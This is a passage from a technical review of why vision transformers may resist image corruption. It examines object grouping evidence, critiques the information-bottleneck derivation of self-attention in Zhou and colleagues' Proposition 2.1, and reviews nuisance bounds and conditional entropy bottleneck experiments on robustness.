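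The probe correctly linked 97.5% of same-object patch pairs in objects of 2 to 4 patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 patches or more. The patches of a dog that fills the frame would form something closer to a chain of overlapping neighbourhoods than a single group.

Averaging within those neighbourhoods could still cancel noise. But a convolution also combines neighbouring patches, so the more local the grouping is, the less it can explain a difference between transformers and convolutional networks. Singal measured the decline but did not isolate its cause, and lists local attention, position encoding and the shapes of annotated objects among the possible causes.

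### Same-object judgements by people and networks

*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with people. In the human experiment, 72 students saw photographs with two dots and judged whether both dots lay on the same object. Each of 255 photographs appeared in four versions, with the dots close or far apart and on the same object or different ones. Distances were equal for "same" and "different" pairs, so the students could not answer from distance alone. They were right 90% of the time.

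For each network, a small classifier received the final-layer features at the two dots. It learned from about 30,000 other dot pairs and then classified the same 1,020 cases that the students judged. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet labels, after pretraining on a larger labelled set | 72.2% | 67.4% |
| DINO | 76.5% | – |
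| MAE | 80.7% | – |
| DINOv2 | 89.0% | – |
| DINOv3 | 91.9% | 86.7% |

The DINOv3 ConvNeXt learned by distillation, which means that it was trained to imitate a DINOv3 transformer.

Adeli and colleagues also measured grouping without a trained classifier. They computed the cosine similarity between the patch at the central dot and every other patch, then checked how well this similarity separated patches inside the object from those outside. This tests the grouping explanation more directly, because it measures whether patches of one object have similar tokens. The DINO family scored highest and the supervised networks lowest.

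Across the nine networks, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.95 with how well each network's features predicted the students' reaction times. The result fits *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023), which models human grouping as attention that spreads through an object from one patch to others with similar features.

The most useful experiment changed the grouping directly. The Gram matrix of an image, as Adeli and colleagues define it, contains the cosine similarity between every pair of patches. It is an affinity matrix that ignores the length of the tokens. They took four supervised networks (two ViTs and two ConvNeXts) and retrained the last block of each with the loss

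L = L_class + 10 · L_Gram

Here L_class is the usual classification loss, and L_Gram is the mean squared difference between the network's Gram matrix and that of a DINOv3 transformer.

Accuracy on the dot task rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points in all four networks, with larger gains in the ViTs. ImageNet accuracy was 74% to 78%, the same as after retraining without the Gram loss. Both architectures can therefore learn much stronger object grouping without a change in accuracy on clean images.

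As a control, Adeli and colleagues trained the two ViTs to imitate DINOv3's summary of the whole image instead of its patch similarities. Agreement with human reaction times, on a scale where 1 is the most that the noise in the human data allows, stayed at about 0.59. With the Gram loss, it rose to 0.72 and 0.70. The gain therefore came from the similarities between patches rather than from training with a better teacher in general.

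The noise experiment by Zhou and colleagues lacked an intervention like the Gram loss, which Adeli and colleagues used to study agreement with people, not corruption robustness.

### Gestalt organization with and without self-attention

In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for Gestalt organization in networks trained with masked autoencoding. They reduced a ViT's activations to a few main directions of variation and displayed these as colours. In some attention heads, the inside of the Kanizsa triangle separated from its surroundings when the notched discs lined up, but not when they were misaligned. Other test images gave patterns consistent with grouping by proximity and continuity, and with a preference for treating convex shapes as the foreground.

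In a ConvNeXt trained with masked autoencoding, the main direction of variation in the activations clearly distinguished object from background on 1,495 photographs with outlined objects, as it did in the ViT. Self-attention is therefore not necessary for this kind of organization.

Their numerical test, DiSRT, uses an original photograph and two synthetic versions of it with similar local texture but a scrambled layout. The image whose final features differ most from the other two counts as the network's choice, and guessing would be right a third of the time. Li, Wen and colleagues describe sensitivity to layout as a necessary condition for Gestalt organization, so a high score doesn't prove that a network forms groups.

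Most supervised networks scored below people, and supervised ViTs did not consistently beat convolutional networks. Training with MAE or CLIP raised the scores considerably, in some cases above the human level. ConvNeXt also improved greatly with masked autoencoding, but the newer version also has a layer that rescales each channel according to its response across the whole image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

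Fine-tuning for ImageNet classification lowered the scores of both MAE and CLIP networks, mostly in the last layers. Li, Wen and colleagues reversed much of this drop by keeping only the strongest 20% to 30% of activations within each channel in some blocks. This raised the score of a fine-tuned ConvNeXt from 69.8 to 94.6 and that of a ConvNeXt without MAE pretraining from 62.1 to 88.1. The researchers describe the link between layout sensitivity and Gestalt-like behaviour as correlational.

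MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, scored higher than larger convolutional networks and ViTs. Li, Wen and colleagues suggest that its squeeze-and-excitation (SE) modules, a form of channel attention, may make it sensitive to global structure, and they recommend investigating this further.

This is a guess based on comparing whole networks, not on removing the SE modules from MobileNetV3 or adding them to another network. SE gives every position some information about the whole image, but only through channel averages, which don't record where anything is. The scrambled images have local features similar to the original's, so their averages are probably similar too. SE would have to work with other layers to detect the change in layout.

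### Training matters at least as much as architecture

In Adeli and colleagues' scores, ViT-B beats ConvNeXt-B by 10.6 points when both are trained with ImageNet labels and by 5.2 points when both are trained with DINOv3. Switching from ImageNet labels to DINOv3 adds 21.3 points for ViT-B and 26.7 for ConvNeXt-B. By this rough comparison, changing the training has two to five times the effect of changing the architecture.

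Part of that effect comes from data, because DINOv2 and DINOv3 trained on far more images. Among the transformers trained without a large dataset, DINO beats label training by 5.9 points and MAE beats it by 10.1. So the training objective alone matters about as much as the architecture, and objective and data together matter considerably more.

The distilled ConvNeXt shows that a convolutional network can reproduce object grouping, but it learned the grouping from a transformer. The ConvNeXt trained with masked autoencoding had no transformer teacher, so it is better evidence that convolutional networks can develop visual organization on their own. However, Li, Wen and colleagues tested whether it separates foreground from background, not whether it separates one object from another.

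These results weaken a simple version of the grouping explanation, in which self-attention produces object groups and convolution does not. Self-attention could still make grouping easier to learn, since transformers scored higher in every matched pair on the dot task and gained more from the Gram loss.

### The measures disagree about masked autoencoding

| Measure | DINOv2 | MAE | Supervised ViT |
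|---|---|---|---|
| Same-object probe (Li, Salehi and colleagues) | 90.2% | 76.3% | 84.2% |
| Two-dot task (Adeli and colleagues) | 89.0% | 80.7% | 70.6–72.2% |
| Sensitivity to layout (Li, Wen and colleagues) | Below MAE | Among the highest | Mostly below people |

DINOv2 ranks first in the table on both object measures, the probe and the dot task, but falls behind MAE on layout. This difference is easy to explain, because identifying which patches share an object and detecting a scrambled scene are different abilities. MAE ranks below a supervised transformer on the probe but above one on the dot task, which is harder to explain because the two are supposed to measure nearly the same thing.

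The two studies differ in several ways that might explain it. Li, Salehi and colleagues report each network's best layer, while Adeli and colleagues use the last one. Using the last layer could lower the scores of supervised networks if their late layers group by class. But Li, Salehi and colleagues found that the supervised ViT's accuracy changed little with depth, so the choice of layer may not explain much.

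The dot task also uses a more flexible classifier, which might extract information from MAE that the simpler probe misses. That can't be the whole explanation either, because MAE still beat the supervised networks when Adeli and colleagues used plain cosine similarity.

The remaining candidate explanations are the images and the networks. ADE20K pairs come from anywhere in a scene, whereas the dot task always starts from an object in the centre and controls for distance. The supervised networks also differed in size and training recipe. None of the studies varies these factors one at a time.

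DeiT-S and the standard ConvNeXt-T learned from ImageNet labels, so the uncertainty affects the kind of network whose robustness is in dispute. A supervised transformer shows a fairly strong object signal when measured with the probe, but on the dot task it scores about 20 points above chance and about 20 points below people.

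## Deriving self-attention from the information bottleneck

Zhou and colleagues base their claim that grouping is an information bottleneck on Proposition 2.1. If its proof is right, the groups in a vision transformer are a by-product of compression.

The derivation is short enough to check line by line. It starts from a real clustering algorithm, but the step from that algorithm to self-attention fails. Both the algorithm and self-attention compute weighted averages of tokens, but they normalize the weights differently, which changes how well small groups survive.

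### The objective and the value of β

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced the idea in *The information bottleneck method*, which defines the relevant part of a signal as the part that helps to predict some other variable. In a photograph of a face, for example, the relevant part might be whatever helps to predict the person's name.

Let X be the input, Y the variable to predict, and Z a representation computed from X. The information bottleneck (IB) chooses Z to minimize

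I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The mutual information I measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term penalizes all the information Z keeps about the input, while the second rewards the information Z provides about Y, weighted by β.

Suppose Z stores one bit about a noisy image, and this bit provides 0.9 bits about the clean version. The objective is then 1 − 0.9β, where lower is better. An output that is the same for every image gives 0. With β = 2, storing the bit gives −0.8, which is better than the constant output. With β = 1, it gives 0.1, which is worse.

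With β = 1, a constant output is optimal for any input. Z depends on Y only through X, so I(Z;Y) can never exceed I(X;Z), by the data-processing inequality. The objective is therefore never below 0, and a constant output reaches 0. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) gives β > 1 as a necessary condition for learning anything else.

The main text of Zhou and colleagues' paper omits β from the objective, which is equivalent to setting β = 1. X is the noisy input and Y is the clean image. With β = 1, the objective equals the information that Z holds about X beyond what Y already determines. With Gaussian noise, any dependence of Z on X adds some of this information. Taken literally, the objective is therefore minimized only when Z ignores the input, which discards the image's content along with the noise.

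This is probably a slip, since their appendix includes β. Their introduction also swaps the two terms, describing the IB as minimizing information about the class labels while maximizing information about the raw input. The formula has the correct signs.

### Clustering as compression

The proof uses a version of the IB for clustering from Still, Bialek and Bottou's *Geometric Clustering using the Information Bottleneck method* (2003). This version compresses the index i of a data point into a cluster label c while keeping as much information as possible about the point's location x. If 196 equally likely image patches are grouped into four equally large clusters, the index carries about 7.6 bits and the label carries 2.

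In a form that matches the notation above, the algorithm repeats three steps:

- **Soft assignment:** q(c|i) = q(c) exp(−β D(i,c)) / Σ_c′ q(c′) exp(−β D(i,c′))
- **Cluster weight:** q(c) = (1/n) Σᵢ q(c|i)
- **Centre update:** μ_c = Σᵢ q(c|i) xᵢ / Σᵢ q(c|i)

Here n is the number of points, and D(i,c) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how poorly cluster c describes the location of point i. The assignment divides each point among the clusters, in shares that add up to one. A cluster receives a larger share if it fits the point well or already has a large weight. Each cluster's new centre is the average location of the points, weighted by their shares in that cluster.

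Still and colleagues use λ = 1/β instead of β. They report that λ below 1 leads to k-means, which assigns each point entirely to the nearest centre. A λ above 1 puts every point in one cluster, which fits the condition β > 1. They tested their algorithm on 2,500 points drawn from four Gaussian distributions. K-means found the best solution from 75.8% of random starting positions, while their algorithm found it from all of them if the initial clusters were wide enough.

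However, the link to k-means has a flaw. Strouse and Schwab (2017) point out in *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering* that Still and colleagues gave every data point an exact location. Two different points then have no overlap, no matter how close they are, so the distance between them cannot affect how the IB groups them. An algebraic error later in the proof put the distances back in. Strouse and Schwab instead spread each point into a small Gaussian, so that nearby points overlap.

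Zhou and colleagues do the same, and their formulas closely follow those of Strouse and Schwab. But they cite Still and colleagues for the claim that the IB promotes clustered codes. Strouse and Schwab are more cautious and note that the ordinary IB tends to use every available cluster. An ordinary IB with as many clusters as tokens therefore needn't produce a few clear groups. Strouse and Schwab prefer a variant, the deterministic IB, which penalizes the entropy of the labels and so favours fewer clusters.

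### The assumptions of Proposition 2.1

Zhou and colleagues apply this algorithm to the n tokens of one image. They assume that:

- Gaussian noise of a small width ε surrounds each token xᵢ.
- A single Gaussian with centre μ_c approximates each cluster, and all clusters share one covariance matrix Σ, which describes their width in each direction.
- The centres are normalized, so that μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c = 1.
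- There are as many clusters as tokens, so each output token can be a cluster centre.

Under these assumptions the divergence becomes

D(i,c) = ½ (μ_c − xᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_c − xᵢ) + constant

Multiplying this out gives three terms. The one that contains only μ_c is ½ for every cluster, because of the normalization. The one that contains only xᵢ is also the same for every cluster. Both cancel in the assignment, which leaves

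q(c|i) = q(c) exp(β μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹xᵢ) / Σ_c′ q(c′) exp(β μ_c′ᵀΣ⁻¹xᵢ)

This looks a lot like attention, since it exponentiates a similarity between two vectors and divides by a total, with 1/β as the temperature. Zhou and colleagues leave out the ½ in D, which is harmless and has the same effect as setting β = 2, so their temperature is 1/2.

Two of the assumptions are less mild than Zhou and colleagues suggest. In their main text, the representation should predict the clean image. In the proof, the noise surrounds the token that the network received, so the algorithm preserves the location of that token, fog included. The clean image no longer appears anywhere. (Whether compression of this kind could still remove a corruption is a separate question.)

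The other difficult assumption is the Gaussian approximation. If ε is small, the true distribution of locations in a cluster is a set of narrow spikes, one for each token. The exact divergence D(i,c) is then −log q(i|c), where q(i|c) is the fraction of cluster c's weight that comes from token i. This doesn't depend on distances, so we have the same problem that Strouse and Schwab found in the earlier paper.

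Distances re-enter the derivation only because Zhou and colleagues replace the spikes with one broad Gaussian. At β = 1, the result is the usual algorithm for fitting a mixture of Gaussians, which one can derive without an information bottleneck. The tokens form clusters under this algorithm, but more because of the approximation than because of the bottleneck.

### Errors in the formula

With n_c for the number of tokens in cluster c, the update in Proposition 2.1 is

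z_c = Σᵢ [log(n_c/n) / (n det Σ)] · [exp(2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹xᵢ) / Σ_c′ exp(2μ_c′ᵀΣ⁻¹xᵢ)] · xᵢ

It differs from the clustering algorithm in three ways.

The cluster weight q(c) is n_c/n. In the deterministic IB, each point i joins the cluster c with the highest value of log q(c) − βD(i,c). The soft version exponentiates that whole expression, which gives q(c) exp(−βD(i,c)). Zhou and colleagues exponentiate only −βD(i,c) and multiply the result by log q(c).

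The multiplier is the logarithm of a fraction, so it is negative. It is −0.69 for a cluster with half of the tokens and −1.39 for a cluster with a quarter of them. The assignments, which should be probabilities, become negative, and smaller clusters get multipliers that are larger in magnitude. Zhou and colleagues place the multiplier in the values V, but V has one entry per token, while the multiplier varies by cluster. This works only if all clusters have the same weight, because the multiplier is then a constant that a learned value matrix could absorb.

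A cluster's centre should be a weighted average, so the update should divide by the cluster's total weight, Σᵢ q(c|i). Zhou and colleagues instead divide by n, the number of tokens. In an image with 196 tokens, the new centre of a cluster with a total weight of 1 is therefore 1/196 of the correct length.

**The missing transpose** matters most. In matrix form, the update becomes softmax(QᵀK/d) times the values, where Q contains the tokens, K contains the cluster centres and d is the temperature. QᵀK has one row per token and one column per cluster. To match the formula above, the softmax must make each row sum to one, which splits each token among the clusters.

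A new cluster centre is then a sum over tokens, down a column of the table, but multiplying the table by the values sums along each row. The result has the form of self-attention but is no longer the update that Zhou and colleagues derived. Transposing the table after the softmax would give the right sum, but the formula would no longer be standard attention.

### Four tokens, two results

In standard attention, each output's weights sum to one over the tokens it averages. In clustering, each token's weights first sum to one over the outputs, and the centre update then divides by the total weight each output received.

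The four tokens from the eigenvalue example, three identical and the fourth at right angles to them, also serve as the initial cluster centres. The cluster weights are equal, and the temperature is 1/2. Before normalization, the weight between identical tokens is e² ≈ 7.39, and the weight between tokens at right angles is 1.

Standard attention gives the fourth token a weight of 7.39/(7.39 + 3) = 0.711 on itself. The other 0.289 goes to the three identical tokens.

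The clustering algorithm assigns 0.711 of the fourth token to its own cluster. It splits each of the three identical tokens among three close centres and one distant one, so only 1/(3 × 7.39 + 1) = 0.043 of each goes to the fourth token's cluster. That cluster's total weight is 0.711 + 3 × 0.043 = 0.841, and the fourth token makes up 0.711/0.841 = 0.846 of it.

| Update for the fourth token | Weight on itself | Weight on the other three together |
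|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 0.711 | 0.289 |
| Clustering algorithm | 0.846 | 0.154 |
| Formula in Proposition 2.1, as printed | −0.246 | −0.045 |

The last row takes det Σ = 1. The printed formula shortens the token and reverses its direction.

The first two rows differ because standard attention counts every token equally, so a large group can outweigh a small one by size alone. In the clustering algorithm, each token in a large group divides its weight among many nearby centres, leaving little for distant ones. Suppose 20 of an image's 196 tokens are identical dog tokens, and the other 176 are identical sky tokens at right angles to them. At the same temperature, one step of standard attention leaves each dog token 46% dog, compared with 77% for one step of the clustering algorithm.

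With equal cluster weights, the two methods agree when the softmax denominators of all tokens are equal. In the four-token example, the denominators are 23.2 for each of the three identical tokens and 10.4 for the fourth. If the tokens instead formed two pairs of identical tokens, all four denominators would be 16.8 and the methods would agree. Photographs rarely divide into groups of equal size and similarity, so this agreement is a special case.

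### Repeating the step

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a stack of attention layers broadly repeats the optimization step. Another difference is that the clustering algorithm moves only the centres, while a transformer also moves the data points, because it computes the next layer's queries, keys and values from the new tokens.

In the earlier example with dog tokens at 0° and 30° and sky tokens at 90° and 120°, repeated attention merged all four tokens by step 17. If we keep those tokens fixed and move only the centres, with the same multiplier of 5 and equal cluster weights, the centres settle into two groups about 89° apart. They stay there however often we repeat the step, because each update is computed from the same dog and sky tokens.

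Residual connections give a real transformer some of this stability, but the proposition doesn't include them.

### Attention that normalizes over clusters

Some networks use the normalization that the derivation requires. The best known is Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It starts with a small number of random vectors, called slots, and updates them over a few rounds. In each round, it divides a fixed total weight for each input feature among the slots, then computes each slot's new value from its old value and a weighted mean of the features.

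*When Slots Compete* (2026) describes this as a learned variant of soft k-means. Locatello and colleagues used CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes with up to six objects, to test how much the learned parts contribute. On a scale where 100 means the slots match the true objects perfectly, the full method scored 98.8 and a version reduced to soft k-means scored 75.5. The clustering rule alone evidently finds much, but not all, of the structure.

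They also tried normalizing over the inputs instead, as ordinary self-attention does. This significantly harmed performance at both finding objects and predicting their properties. So the choice of normalization matters, at least when a few slots have to represent a whole scene. The experiment doesn't show what the same change would do in an image classifier with 196 tokens.

The missing division in Proposition 2.1 may be easier to repair. When Locatello and colleagues replaced the weighted mean with a weighted sum, performance dropped, but adding a normalization layer after the sum largely restored it. In a standard vision transformer, the residual connection adds the old token before the next normalization layer, so a centre that is 196 times too short would barely change the token unless the learned value matrix were large enough to compensate.

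*kMaX-DeepLab* (2022) applies the same idea to segmentation. Earlier networks updated each region's vector with a softmax over thousands of pixels. *kMaX-DeepLab* instead assigns every pixel entirely to the best-matching of 128 clusters, as k-means does. With a ResNet-50 to extract features, it scored 53.0 on COCO. Mask2Former, the best earlier network with the same ResNet, scored 51.9. The two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assignment rule.

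In *Perceptual Group Tokenizer*, Deng, Chen and Li (2023) built an entire image network from grouping steps of this type, without self-attention. A linear classifier trained on the network's features reached 80.3% on clean ImageNet images, so grouping can support a competitive network. They also suggest viewing a vision transformer as a grouping network with as many groups as tokens.

This is the most sympathetic reading of Proposition 2.1, but it doesn't fix the proof. Deng and colleagues describe the equivalence as a thought experiment in which each token belongs entirely to its own group, so the assignment step doesn't group anything.

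### Standard attention as averaging towards centres

Ding, Fan and colleagues worked out the relation between attention and mixtures of Gaussians in *Attention that does not Explain Away* (2020), two years before Zhou and colleagues. In standard attention, the keys of the input tokens act as the fixed centres of the mixture. Each query acts as a data point, and the update moves it towards a position that is more likely under the mixture. *Improving Transformers with Probabilistic Attention Keys* (2021) gives a similar interpretation, in which an attention weight is the probability that a given key produced the query.

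In clustering, the outputs are the centres and the inputs are the data. Ding and colleagues reversed the roles to match this and obtained an attention rule with two normalizations, which is the same as the corrected update above when the cluster weights are equal. They consider this rule the more natural of the two, because statisticians usually estimate centres from data, not the reverse.

The two rules also differ in what they can discard. Standard attention can ignore an input token completely if every output gives it a weight near zero. Ding and colleagues found that this happened to most of the inputs in a network that answers questions about images. With the clustering rule's double normalization, each of the n input tokens receives a total weight of at least 1/n across the outputs. The clustering rule therefore has to keep some of a badly corrupted patch, while standard attention can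 drop it. However, standard attention can also drop a patch that shows the object in the image.

Ding and colleagues compared the two rules in several networks:

| Task | Standard attention | Double normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| GLUE, a set of language tasks | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| RACE, a reading test | 74.2 | 74.3 |

The gains are small, and the one on RACE is within the margin of error. None of the tests used corrupted images.

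Standard attention does have a precise connection to noise removal. In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) considered a network that receives many clean tokens and one token with added Gaussian noise, and has to estimate the clean version of the noisy one. If the clean tokens all have the same length, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error approaches

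x̂ = Σₜ xₜ exp(xₜᵀx̃/σ²) / Σₜ exp(xₜᵀx̃/σ²)

as the number of clean tokens grows. Here x̃ is the noisy token, the xₜ are the clean ones, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is standard softmax attention, normalized over the tokens it averages, with the noise variance as its temperature. Smart and colleagues also trained one-layer networks from random weights on such tasks, and these recovered the optimal solution.

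The result explains the 0.711 in the four-token example. Suppose three quarters of clean tokens are of one kind and a quarter are of the other, the noise variance is 1/2, and a noisy token appears exactly where the rarer kind lies. The probability that it is of the rarer kind is 0.711, since the common kind is three times as likely beforehand. Counting every token equally is correct for this estimate, though it is a mistake for finding cluster centres.

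This gives better support than Proposition 2.1 for the intuition that attention can average away noise, and it needs no bottleneck. However, it assumes the other tokens are clean. In a corrupted photograph, noise affects every patch, so the tokens that should guide the estimate are noisy too. Fog is even harder to average away, because it shifts many tokens in a similar direction and an average would preserve the shift.

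### Learned projections in real layers

Even the corrected update describes only some of the attention layers that a transformer could learn. In the derivation, Σ⁻¹ determines the similarity between a token and a centre. It is the inverse of a covariance matrix, so it is symmetric and has only positive eigenvalues. With normalized centres, a token therefore always gives the most weight to the nearest centre. A transformer learns W_Q and W_K separately, and their product need not have these properties. The late layers in which Pan and colleagues found more attention to dissimilar tokens don't fit the clustering interpretation well.

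The values raise a similar problem. A cluster centre is an average of the tokens, but a transformer multiplies the tokens by a learned matrix W_V before averaging them. This can rotate them, reverse them or remove some of their features, so the output may not be close to the original tokens.

Zhou and colleagues also treat n_c and Σ as learnable variables. In the clustering algorithm, the cluster weights come from the assignments in the current image and change at every step. A photograph with one dog should have different values from a photograph with a crowd, but a parameter fixed after training has the same value for both.

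Finally, a real layer has several heads, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a mixture of information bottlenecks. They varied the number of heads while keeping the total number of channels fixed. More heads improved robustness, but having fewer channels per head reduced clean accuracy, and the best compromise was 32 channels per head. This result helps with designing a network but doesn't test the interpretation, because adding heads could improve robustness even if the heads performed no compression. Still, the interpretation motivated the channel attention in FAN, which Zhou and colleagues designed to combine the heads.

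## Whether compression removes image corruption

Self-attention may not carry out the clustering algorithm in Proposition 2.1, but it could still compress an image in a looser sense. This compression could explain robustness only if it removed some of the noise or fog.

### The nuisance bound

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved a result of this kind. Let X be the image, Y its label, N a nuisance such as fog, and Z the representation. If Z is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything the image reveals about the label, then

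I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y)

The left side is the information the representation Z contains about the nuisance, and the right side is the information it contains about the image beyond what the label requires. If that excess is zero, Z contains no information about the fog.

Z depends on the label Y and the nuisance N only through the image X, so I(Z;X) is at least I(Z;Y,N), which equals I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N). Because the label and the nuisance are independent, I(Z;Y|N) is at least I(Z;Y), which equals I(X;Y) when Z is sufficient. Therefore I(Z;X) ≥ I(Z;N) + I(X;Y), and subtracting I(X;Y) from both sides gives the bound.

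Suppose each image in a set shows a dog or a cat, with or without fog, and all four combinations are equally common. The label and the presence of fog then each carry one bit of information. A representation that stores both has two bits, and the bound limits its information about the fog to one bit. If it stores only the label, it has one bit and the limit falls to zero.

The result depends on several conditions:

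- **Z must be sufficient.** A representation that stores only the fog also has one bit. The formula would promise that it reveals nothing about the fog, when it reveals nothing else. Compression helps only if the label survives it.
- **The nuisance must be independent of the label.** This holds for ImageNet-C, because Hendrycks and Dietterich applied every corruption to every image. It often fails in ordinary photographs. Snow is more common around sled dogs than around lizards, so a network may have good reason to keep it.
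- **The nuisance must reach Z only through the image.** This is true of any classifier that receives nothing else.

Achille and Soatto also show that, for some nuisance, the two sides of the bound differ by no more than the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the image. So if the image fully determines the label, any excess information is about some nuisance.

A further result is that the last layer of a network is less sensitive to nuisances than the layers before it, provided that the last layer is still sufficient and each layer depends only on the previous one. Residual connections violate the second condition within a block, but Achille and Soatto note that each block as a whole still depends only on the previous block.

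The bound isn't specific to attention, so it gives no reason to expect a vision transformer to be more robust than a ResNet-50. Achille and Soatto's examples of bottlenecks are pooling layers, which convolutional networks use, and dropout, which randomly switches off features during training.

### Predicting the clean image instead of the label

Zhou and colleagues use the clean image, not the label, as the variable to predict. Random noise is still a nuisance because it is independent of the clean image. But a sufficient representation must now keep all the information the corrupted image contains about the clean one, which is so strict a requirement that the bound no longer helps.

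If a single brightness value varies across clean images with mean 0 and variance 1, and corruption adds Gaussian noise with variance 1, then the best estimate of the clean value from an input of 1.6 is 0.8. This estimate has a lower expected error than the input. However, doubling it recovers 1.6, noise included, so it contains exactly as much information about the noise as the input does.

The same happens with whole images, as long as clean images vary in every direction. Each noisy image implies slightly different probabilities for the clean one, so a sufficient representation has to distinguish all the noisy images. A representation can therefore discard noise only by also losing some information about the clean image. Labels are much coarser than images, so a representation can keep the information about the label and still discard much of the image.

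### Corruptions that are missing from the training images

The information terms in the bound are averages over one distribution of images, labels and nuisances. If no training image contains synthetic fog, N is constant during training, so I(Z;N) is zero for every network, whether or not it is robust.

For example, a network might compute Z = a + wb, where a is the evidence for "dog" over "cat", b is the strength of the fog, and w is a learned weight. If b is zero in every training image, w affects neither the training loss nor the amount of compression. Compressing the training images more therefore doesn't favor w = 0, which ignores fog, over w = 5, which could make the network misclassify foggy photographs.

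Achille and Soatto anticipate part of this problem. They assume only that the representation remains sufficient on test images, not that those images follow the training distribution, and they acknowledge that this assumption may fail if the test images are entirely different. But an explanation of robustness on ImageNet-C can't assume sufficiency, because it has to explain whether the representation keeps the information about the label when the image is corrupted.

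In practice the gap is only partial, because ordinary photographs contain some noise and haze, and augmentation adds other distortions. RandAugment, which Zhou and colleagues used, changes contrast and brightness, among other things. Their scores for individual corruptions suggest that the training recipe matters a great deal for fog. ViT-S labelled 50.6% of foggy images correctly, while DeiT-S, which has a modern recipe and more blocks, labelled 61.1% correctly. The recipe raised average ImageNet-C accuracy from 54.2% to 57.1%, and the extra blocks added only about another point.

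### Measuring the information in a network

It is also hard to tell whether an ordinary network compresses at all. A number between 0 and 1 can carry 10 bits if we round it to 10 binary digits, 20 bits if we round it to 20, and any number of bits if we don't round it. Most trained networks are deterministic and, in theory, compute with unrounded numbers, so the mutual information between a continuous input and its representation is usually infinite.

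On a finite set of images, the mutual information between images and representations is the same for every network that gives each image a different representation. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) shows that for deterministic networks, the information bottleneck objective is either infinite for almost all weights or piecewise constant, so gradient descent can't minimize it.

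They also pointed out that mutual information doesn't depend on the geometry of a representation. Suppose one network represents dogs as −1 and cats as +1, and another represents them as 0 and 0.001. Both representations carry one bit, but a tiny disturbance is enough to make the second network misclassify an image. A low value of the bottleneck objective therefore doesn't guarantee robustness.

Researchers often get finite values by rounding the features or adding noise to them before measuring. The result then depends on the scale of the features. With noise of variance 1, a Gaussian feature of variance 100 carries 3.3 bits. If a layer divides that feature by 10, the feature appears to carry only 0.5 bits, although the next layer could recover the original by multiplying by 10.

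Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, examined a theory that networks first fit their training data and then compress it, and that this compression is why they generalize. They found that none of the theory's main claims hold in general. Compression depends mostly on the activation function. It appears with tanh, which flattens out at both ends, but not with ReLU, which is flat only on one side. Vision transformers usually use GELU, which is closer to ReLU.

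One result from Saxe and colleagues is more favourable to the grouping explanation. They found that when only part of the input mattered for the task, networks compressed the irrelevant part, even though the total information about the input could keep rising during training. A transformer could therefore lose information about fog without compressing the image overall.

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the compression in information plane studies is often geometric, meaning that representations move closer together without necessarily losing mutual information with the input. This describes token grouping quite well, and closer representations may help a classifier. But the nuisance bound applies to mutual information, so evidence of geometric compression isn't enough to apply it.

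### Networks trained with a bottleneck

Adding noise inside the network largely avoids these problems because it makes the mutual information finite. Researchers can then penalize this information during training and test whether robustness improves.

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) proposed that networks fail to generalize robustly partly because they retain too much information. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) penalizes I(X;Z|Y), the information the representation Z contains about the image X once the label Y is known. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) applied CEB to ResNets on ImageNet.

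They changed only the end of the network. For an image x, the ResNet outputs a vector f(x), and training adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to get z. Each class y also has a learned centre μ_y. On average, the loss is

L = −log q(y|z) + ½e^(−ρ) ‖f(x) − μ_y‖²

where q(y|z) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The second term pulls images of the same class towards one point, and a lower ρ makes this pull stronger. At test time there is no added noise.

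Fischer and Alemi trained 86 networks. The table compares ordinary training with the bottleneck. For each network, it uses the ρ that gave the best accuracy on clean images, so the choice of ρ didn't depend on ImageNet-C. AutoAugment is a set of image distortions used in training.

| Network | AutoAugment | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 24.0 → 22.8 | 77.0 → 72.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 22.5 → 21.9 | 64.4 → 62.1 |
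| ResNet-50, twice as wide | Yes | 21.8 → 20.2 | 62.0 → 57.8 |
| ResNet-152 | No | 22.4 → 21.6 | 71.9 → 65.7 |
| ResNet-152 | Yes | 20.7 → 19.9 | 57.4 → 55.0 |
| ResNet-152, twice as wide | Yes | 20.7 → 19.3 | 57.8 → 53.2 |

The bottleneck lowered mCE in every comparison, and better clean accuracy doesn't account for all of the improvement. ResNet-50's retention rose from 51% to 56% without AutoAugment and from 63% to 65% with it. But AutoAugment alone lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 12.6 points, while the bottleneck alone lowered it by 5.0, and the bottleneck helped standard-width networks less when they already used AutoAugment.

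A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. Fischer and Alemi report an mCE of 61.2 with a weak bottleneck (ρ = 5) and 52.0 with a strong one (ρ = 0), but they also write that only networks with ρ of at least 1 trained successfully. They later learned that AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 settings include changes to brightness and contrast, which amounts to training on two of the test corruptions.

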